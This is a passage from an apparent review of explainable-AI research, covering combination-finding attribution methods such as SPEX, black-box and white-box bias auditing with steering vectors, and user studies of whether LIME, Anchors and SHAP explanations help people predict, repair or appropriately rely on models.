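| Flan-UL2, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Text only | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Flan-T5-Large, questions | Probabilities | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME's advantage was clear for DistilBart but small elsewhere, and removing one unit at a time was nearly as good in two of the four rows. The text-only rows also used the same similarity score to make and evaluate the explanations, so they don't show that the score was good.

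### SPEX and ProxySPEX: finding combinations

Adding a term for every pair or larger group of sentences soon becomes impractical, as it did for LIME's quadratic surrogates. *SPEX*, by Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), relies on only a few of these combinations having a large effect. Its surrogate is

f(m) ≈ Σ_k F(k) · (−1)^(number of units in k that are present)

where m is a mask, k is a set of units and F(k) is that set's coefficient. SPEX chooses its masks according to an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Each important set leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs, so the program can identify the set without trying every possibility.

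SPEX can handle about 1,000 units, but explaining 100 units takes roughly 20,000 queries, which would cost $25 at the same price per call. Kang and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.2-3B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several articles. In one example with 128 sentences, the most important group of three was the same three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

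Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model queries about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of units matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Boosted trees learn this pattern well, so the program queries the model on random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs and converts the trees into the same type of formula that SPEX produces. About 200 terms of that formula are enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

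Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks for an input of n units, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 units. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA with 64 to 128 sentences, and other models on word-level reading questions, film reviews and captioned photographs. On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a linear Lasso model. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of queries grew, while the linear model stopped, so extra queries help only if the surrogate can represent what they reveal.

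Both methods need a numerical score for each mask. Their experiments on generated answers based this score on the probability of the original answer, so neither study shows how well the methods work when only the output text is available.

### When a document repeats itself

Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports with charts and tables. For 19.5% of the test questions in one benchmark, a required fact also appeared outside the location marked as the correct source. Among questions about financial reports, the figure was 54%.

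They then took questions that had such copies and that a model had answered correctly, and hid either the marked location or every known copy. The table shows how often the model still answered correctly.

| Model | Marked location hidden | Every known copy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76% | 20% |

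Each row covers only 25 to 32 questions, but the difference is large for every model. Hiding only one location would make many of these answers falsely appear independent of the document. Yuan and colleagues found that hiding automatically detected copies together closed 78% of the gap to hiding every annotated copy.

Hiding every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact, but not which copy the model used. In the bridge example, one model might read only B when both passages are present, and use D when B is missing. Another might read only D when both are present, and use B when D is missing. The two models give the same outputs under every mask.

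The model may also have learned the fact in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removal scores reveal where a claim came from. It measured AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing one passage at a time gave AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, with 64 masks per claim, gave 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. The suggested reason is that removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer at once, instead of forcing the model to choose between them. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model got the claim from that passage. This is consistent with ContextCite's earlier results, which measured how well it predicts the effect of deleting text.

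### Using a second model to fill in the scores

When an API returns only text, the probabilities can also come from a different model. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) keep the closed model's answer fixed and use a smaller open model to calculate how likely that answer is as parts of the prompt are removed. This greatly reduces the number of paid calls. In tests on HotpotQA and a small set of multiple-choice questions, the method gave more informative explanations than removing one unit at a time.

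In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a stand-in for the closed model. They collect the model's prompts and responses and train a network to score how well a prompt and a response fit together. They then use that network to train a second one, which picks out the influential sentences in the prompt. Explaining a new answer requires no further API calls, but each closed model needs its own training run.

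In both cases, the explanation applies to the closed model only as far as the stand-in resembles it. A small model might rely on passage B where the large one relies on D. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. A user can check the result with a few API calls by deleting the top-ranked sentences from the real prompt, taking the precautions about repeated facts.

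### Which inputs matter, and what the model does with them

Even a perfect surrogate for the masked prompts would not reveal how the model reaches its answer, as with the two programs for the "or" example. Suppose passage B says that construction began in 1924, took eight years and ended with the opening in 1932. One model copies the date, and another adds eight to 1924. Both answer "1932" when B is present and fail when it is missing, so masking whole passages gives them identical explanations. Changing "eight years" to "nine years" might separate them, because the second model would answer "1933". But that query would show only that the answer depends on the duration.

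Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. They applied SPEX to the model's raw score for "true" and found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible, but the queries establish only that those words jointly affected the score. Asking the model to explain its answer wouldn't settle the matter either, because the explanation would be another generated output.

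Butler and colleagues draw the same boundary, and leave the question of how a model computes its answer to mechanistic interpretability.

### Auditing for bias from outside and inside

An auditor may care more about whether a model treats groups of people differently than about any one answer. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, because auditors can find only the failures that their chosen inputs trigger. Access to weights, activations and gradients lets auditors search more widely and may show what causes a failure. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, by Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), adds that small changes in wording can alter a test's result, and that developers can train a model to pass the tests they expect.

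They compared the two kinds of access on four simulated tasks: criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and three models specialised in law, finance or medicine. The black-box baseline involved changing the gender or race indicated in the prompt and comparing the average outputs. For credit scoring, this meant describing each of 1,000 loan applicants as female or male and comparing the predicted probability of bad credit.

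The internal method removes the explicit label from the prompt and changes the model's activations. It uses a steering vector v, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept such as gender. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the steps are as follows:

1. Find v from sentences that express the concept to different degrees.
2. Remove from h whatever it already contains along that direction, relative to neutral text.
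3. Add λ·v, with λ running from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and record the output each time.
4. Fit a straight line to the outputs. Its slope is the bias score.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline found a difference of only 0.69 percentage points between women and men, while steering gave a score of −5.11. Cyberey and colleagues then ran a second black-box test, which replaced the gender label with a first name. The table shows the results of this test for names given almost entirely to girls or almost entirely to boys. Negative scores mean fewer predictions of bad credit for women.

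| Model | Black-box, stated gender | Black-box, first names | Steering, two different vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 and −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 and −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 and −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 and −2.15 |

Steering revealed a sensitivity in Llama-3.1-8B that the stated-gender test had almost entirely missed, and it found the same direction of bias in the finance model as the names test did. But the names test also used only inputs and outputs, so the result shows a weakness in the stated-gender test, not in black-box tests generally. The sizes of the steering and black-box scores aren't directly comparable, because a steering score is the change over one unit of λ, half its range from −1 to 1, while a black-box score is the difference between two groups of prompts.

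The trial task is harder to interpret. Saul-7B, the legal model, had to decide from a short transcript whether to convict a defendant. In the baseline test, the conviction rate was 2.91 points higher for African American Language than for mainstream white English. Steering towards the model's representation of black speakers gave a score of 19.66 with a vector from one layer and 4.62 with a vector from another. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the conviction rate was 14.70 points lower for black defendants. Cyberey and colleagues see the disagreement between the two black-box tests as evidence that such tests are unreliable. Both may also be correct, if the model reacts differently to a stated race and to a dialect. The gap between the two steering scores shows that the internal method also depends on the auditor's choices.

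Both methods found little bias in admissions and medicine, so steering doesn't indicate bias in every domain. In credit scoring, steering barely changed the influence of other variables, such as credit history, which makes it less likely that the vectors were accidentally altering something else.

The comparison supports Casper and colleagues' argument in one respect. An auditor with only an API has to think of the names test, and there are too many indirect signs of gender to try them all. Steering can reveal a sensitivity before anyone knows which words trigger it. But it requires the weights, and Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain which phrases in a prompt cause the change. The names test shows that real applicants' names could affect their credit scores, which is closer to what a regulator would need to establish.

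## Do these explanations help people predict or correct a model?

An explanation may describe a model accurately and still not help the person reading it. Researchers mainly test whether explanations help by giving people one of three tasks: predicting the model's output on new inputs, choosing between models or repairing a faulty one, or making decisions with the model's advice. In the third task, people succeed if they accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, someone may learn to predict that a loan model will reject an applicant but still be unable to tell whether the rejection is a mistake.

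### The husky and the wolf

In a small 2016 test of people reading LIME explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

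The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw the classifier's predictions for ten photographs. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

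Every student saw the explanations, so we can't tell how much the answers would have changed after a second look at the photographs alone. But a second look is unlikely to account for 13 more students mentioning snow. The bigger limitation is that the flaw was easy to recognise. Anyone can see snow in a highlighted patch and knows that it isn't part of a wolf. If a loan model gave slightly too much weight to length of employment, the explanation would list a feature that looks reasonable, and the reader would have no reason to object.

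### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people without training in machine learning could pick the better of two classifiers. Both sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". They trained one on the original posts, which contained accidental clues. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. They trained the other on posts from which they had removed many such clues by hand, then tested both classifiers on web pages about the two subjects.

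| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the usual test score would choose the wrong classifier. Crowd workers instead compared explanations of up to six words each, for up to six documents. Each of four conditions had 100 workers and paired either LIME or a greedy method with documents chosen either at random or by submodular pick, the procedure for selecting varied explanations. Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in every condition, and did best with LIME and submodular pick.

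No group saw the documents without explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the explanations helped. Ribeiro and colleagues do cite an earlier study by Groce and colleagues in which participants missed the serious problems in this dataset even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes.

In a further experiment, workers repaired the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten workers each read ten explanations of ten words, and the researchers retrained the classifier without the words that each worker had marked. Five new workers then repeated the process for each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more did so for each of the next 50, which produced 250 final classifiers. Each round took a worker an average of 3.6 minutes. With submodular pick, workers removed a total of about 200 words for each final classifier. Accuracy improved on the web pages,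 which the workers had never seen.

This worked because the misleading words looked out of place in a discussion of religion. The workers judged words only by their meaning, so they would probably have missed a religious word that misled the classifier. The simulated users in the same paper had an even easier task, because Ribeiro and colleagues assumed they would recognise every untrustworthy feature in an explanation.

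### Predicting a model from rules or weights

In their 2018 paper on Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated readers who used the explanation of one prediction to predict the model's output on other rows. They tested three kinds of model on each of three datasets, covering income, re-arrest and loans. Readers of anchors were right 93.4% to 99.7% of the time. Naive readers of LIME, who applied its weights to every row, however different from the one explained, were right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time.

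The comparison is uneven because the simulated anchor reader answered only when the rule applied, which was in 1.1% to 28.6% of rows, while the naive LIME reader always answered. Ribeiro and colleagues added a second LIME reader that skipped rows when its certainty, based on the weights, fell below a cut-off. They tuned the cut-off until this reader was as precise as the anchor reader. It then answered more rows than the anchor reader in five of the nine tests and fewer in four. A real reader couldn't tune the cut-off this way without already knowing the model's outputs.

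They also tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted the outputs of an income model, a re-arrest model and a model that answered multiple-choice questions about two photographs. They were to answer only if very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know". In the table, precision is the share of attempted predictions that were right. The last column is precision multiplied by the share attempted, which is roughly the share of all cases the students predicted correctly.

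| Task and number of explanations | Precision, LIME / anchors | Cases attempted, LIME / anchors | Correct out of all cases, LIME / anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% / 100% | 89.2% / 43.1% | 61% / 43% |
| Income, two | 89.9% / 87.4% | 78.5% / 62.3% | 71% / 54% |
| Re-arrest, one | 98.1% / 97.8% | 55.4% / 24.6% | 54% / 24% |
| Re-arrest, two | 72.9% / 95.8% | 63.1% / 45.4% | 46% / 43% |
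| First photograph, one | 57.5% / 93.0% | 71.5% / 31.9% | 41% / 30% |
| Second photograph, one | 76.3% / 98.9% | 54.2% / 27.3% | 41% / 27% |

Anchors gave much higher precision than LIME in four of the six rows. LIME did as well on the re-arrest data with one explanation, and slightly better on the income data with two. In every row, students with anchors attempted fewer cases, so students with LIME predicted more cases correctly. But the LIME users usually made more mistakes too. On the first photograph, they were wrong on about 30% of all the questions, compared with 2% for anchor users. The LIME users' precision there was below the 61.5% that students achieved with no explanation.

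Which result is better depends on how harmful a mistake would be. An auditor who can query the model on doubtful cases should prefer anchors, because another query can resolve an "I don't know". LIME may be more useful to someone who needs at least a guess for most cases. Students were also faster with anchors. With one explanation, they took 3.7 to 14.4 seconds per prediction, compared with 8.6 to 28.5 seconds with LIME, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors. Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance, since only about half of the students used each method on a given task.

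### A stricter test of prediction

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) criticised the design of the 2018 study. If people can skip cases, the score favours explanations that apply to very few inputs. People can also score well without understanding the model by guessing the true answer, because an accurate model usually gives it. Hase and Bansal therefore required a prediction for every case and chose cases so that the model was right on half of them.

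They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses from two kinds of test:

- In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations, and repeated the predictions.
- In counterfactual simulation, students saw an input and the model's output, and predicted whether the output would change for an altered copy. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

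The table combines the two tests. The figures after ± give the 95% confidence intervals.

| | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Change with LIME, in percentage points | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Change with Anchors, in percentage points | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |

Only LIME on the income data produced a statistically significant gain (p = 0.014). Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two datasets. If none of the methods worked, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result that strong about 13% of the time, so the gain is encouraging but not conclusive. The intervals are also wide enough that Anchors could have improved accuracy by ten points without the study detecting it. Showing students several kinds of explanation together didn't produce a significant gain.

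One film review shows how LIME and Anchors can both fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but rated it negative after "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". The anchor for the original review was the single word "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the altered version. LIME listed all three changed words but gave them weights below 0.04, so nothing suggested that changing them would reverse the prediction. After students saw explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods need to separate the conditions sufficient for a prediction from those necessary for it.

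*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the students with a program that learned to predict the model from examples. After 16 training examples, its accuracy was 94.2% with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% with no explanation. The students' accuracy followed the same order, at 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7%. This suggests that LIME's explanations of the income data contain more usable information than Anchors'. But the program received an explanation of each input whose output it had to predict, and LIME's weights add up to an estimate of that output. The students did not receive these explanations in forward simulation.

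### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. LIME was among the highest-rated methods on both datasets, although it didn't clearly help students on the film reviews. Ratings didn't reliably predict whether a student would get the next answer right. For film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the true relationship could be zero.

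*Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) measured how accurately participants guessed a classifier's output from a text alone and then with an explanation. The explanations changed their accuracy by at least 12.9%. Integrated Gradients helped them most but left them least confident. Yet when participants compared the explanations directly, they rated LIME above Integrated Gradients on four of five criteria.

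The wording of an explanation can have a similar effect. *Features of Explainability* (2022) compared causal explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "with £5,000 more income, the loan would have been approved". The 127 participants found counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more, but predicted a simple system's decisions no more accurately with them than with causal ones. They also understood explanations about categories more readily than those about continuous quantities.

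People can trust an explanation method more even when it makes their decisions less fair. In *OpenHEXAI* (2024), people made decisions about credit and re-arrest using explanations from LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They generally trusted LIME most, but objective measures showed that it made their decisions less fair. Their survey answers suggested the opposite, so a developer who chose a method by asking users which they preferred would have missed the loss of fairness.

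### Following the right advice

*From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of a model's wrong answers that a person taking its advice follows, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that the person rejects. A helpful explanation should lower at least one of these rates without raising the other.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications after eight practice cases. One group worked without a model. The other five saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence and its 83% accuracy on test data. Four of these five groups also saw an explanation: SHAP scores, an anchor, similar past cases or counterfactual examples. Cau and Spano chose cases so that the model was right on only five out of eight, to see whether people followed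 its mistakes.

The researchers expected SHAP scores to give the highest accuracy, but participants who saw them were no more accurate than those in the other conditions. Counterfactual examples raised overall accuracy, even though participants found them harder to understand.

The model's stated confidence strongly affected people's decisions. They followed confident predictions more often and found those decisions easier. Relying on confidence was a poor strategy here, because the model was right on two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. Confidence helped more in *Engaging with AI* (2025), where displaying it significantly improved people's ability to follow right suggestions and reject wrong ones. Written explanations brought only a small, non-significant gain in that study. The difference in how much confidence helped may be partly due to how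 well it matched the model's accuracy.

Other experiments from 2025, which used explanations written by language models instead of ones computed from altered inputs, give similar reasons for caution. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced reliance on wrong ones. In *From Text to Trust*, adding a language model's analysis to another model's recommendation made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

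### Why the studies reach different results

The choice of cases can change an explanation's apparent benefit, even if the explanation doesn't help people tell good advice from bad. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow a model's yes-or-no advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the model is right on 83% of the cases, people's accuracy rises by 6.6 points. If it is right on 62.5%, as in Cau and Spano's experiment, accuracy rises by 2.5 points, and if it is right on 40%, accuracy falls by 2 points.

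Reporting over-reliance and under-reliance separately would reveal this, but many studies don't. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists 13 studies that measured over-reliance and only 8 that measured under-reliance. If a study measures only over-reliance, an explanation that makes people ignore the model completely would count as a success.

The husky explanations reduced trust because they showed an obvious flaw, but an explanation can also hide one. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 41 participants. They were 9.8 times more likely to trust a model when they saw a misleading explanation than when they saw the model alone, although the model made the same wrong decisions in both cases. Readers in both experiments probably judged the model by whether the features in the explanation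 looked sensible. This works only if the explanation is faithful and the reader knows which features should matter.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help people use explanations. Cau and Spano cite Wang and Yin (2022), who studied predictions of reoffending and found that feature scores met more of the goals of an explanation when users had some expertise in the task. Personality seems less important. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) tested LIME explanations of a classifier for toxic comments and found that gender, expertise and most personality traits had little influence on understanding or trust. Older participants and those who scored higher on openness understood the explanations slightly less well. Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy between people who enjoy demanding mental tasks and people who don't.

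*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compared SHAP with a form of occlusion for explaining estimates of cancer risk. Participants chose which of four descriptions correctly stated what a feature's percentage meant. The format of the explanation affected comprehension and trust more than the choice between SHAP and occlusion did. A comparison that shows one method as a chart and another as text may therefore measure the effect of the format.

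### When two methods disagree

Professionals often use several explanation methods and must decide what to do when the results conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, they mostly meant that the methods listed different top features, ranked them differently or gave the same feature opposite signs. All but one said that the scores weren't comparable between methods.

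Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 other people, some from universities and some from industry. Each pair explained one prediction by a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants. When participants saw a disagreement, they often chose neither explanation. KernelSHAP was the most popular choice, selected in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, while gradient × input was selected in only 7.0%. The most common reasons were as follows:

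- One method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%).
- One explanation matched the participant's intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP were better suited to tables (23%).

None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Choosing by intuition is especially risky because the most valuable explanations may be surprising. A student who expected the husky classifier to rely on ears and snouts might have rejected LIME's explanation because it highlighted snow.

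Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the best-documented one, and five had no way to decide. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, represents 12 people.

Agreement between methods can also give false reassurance. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that flags suspicious activity on Amazon's cloud service. LIME and SHAP agreed on the three most influential features in 91.4% of 500 flagged cases, which the paper treats as strong evidence that its explanations are consistent. But both methods alter or remove features, so they can agree because of a shared flaw, such as relying on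 unrealistic inputs.

An analyst with query access can often test the disputed feature directly. One of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen one explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards denying a loan and another in which it counted towards approval. Changing only the bankruptcy entry and querying the model again would show how that change affects the decision. If the applicant's debts would realistically change too, the analyst can alter both and compare the results. These tests take only a few queries and provide evidence about the model in question, which choosing an explanation because it comes from a favourite method or a newer paper does not.
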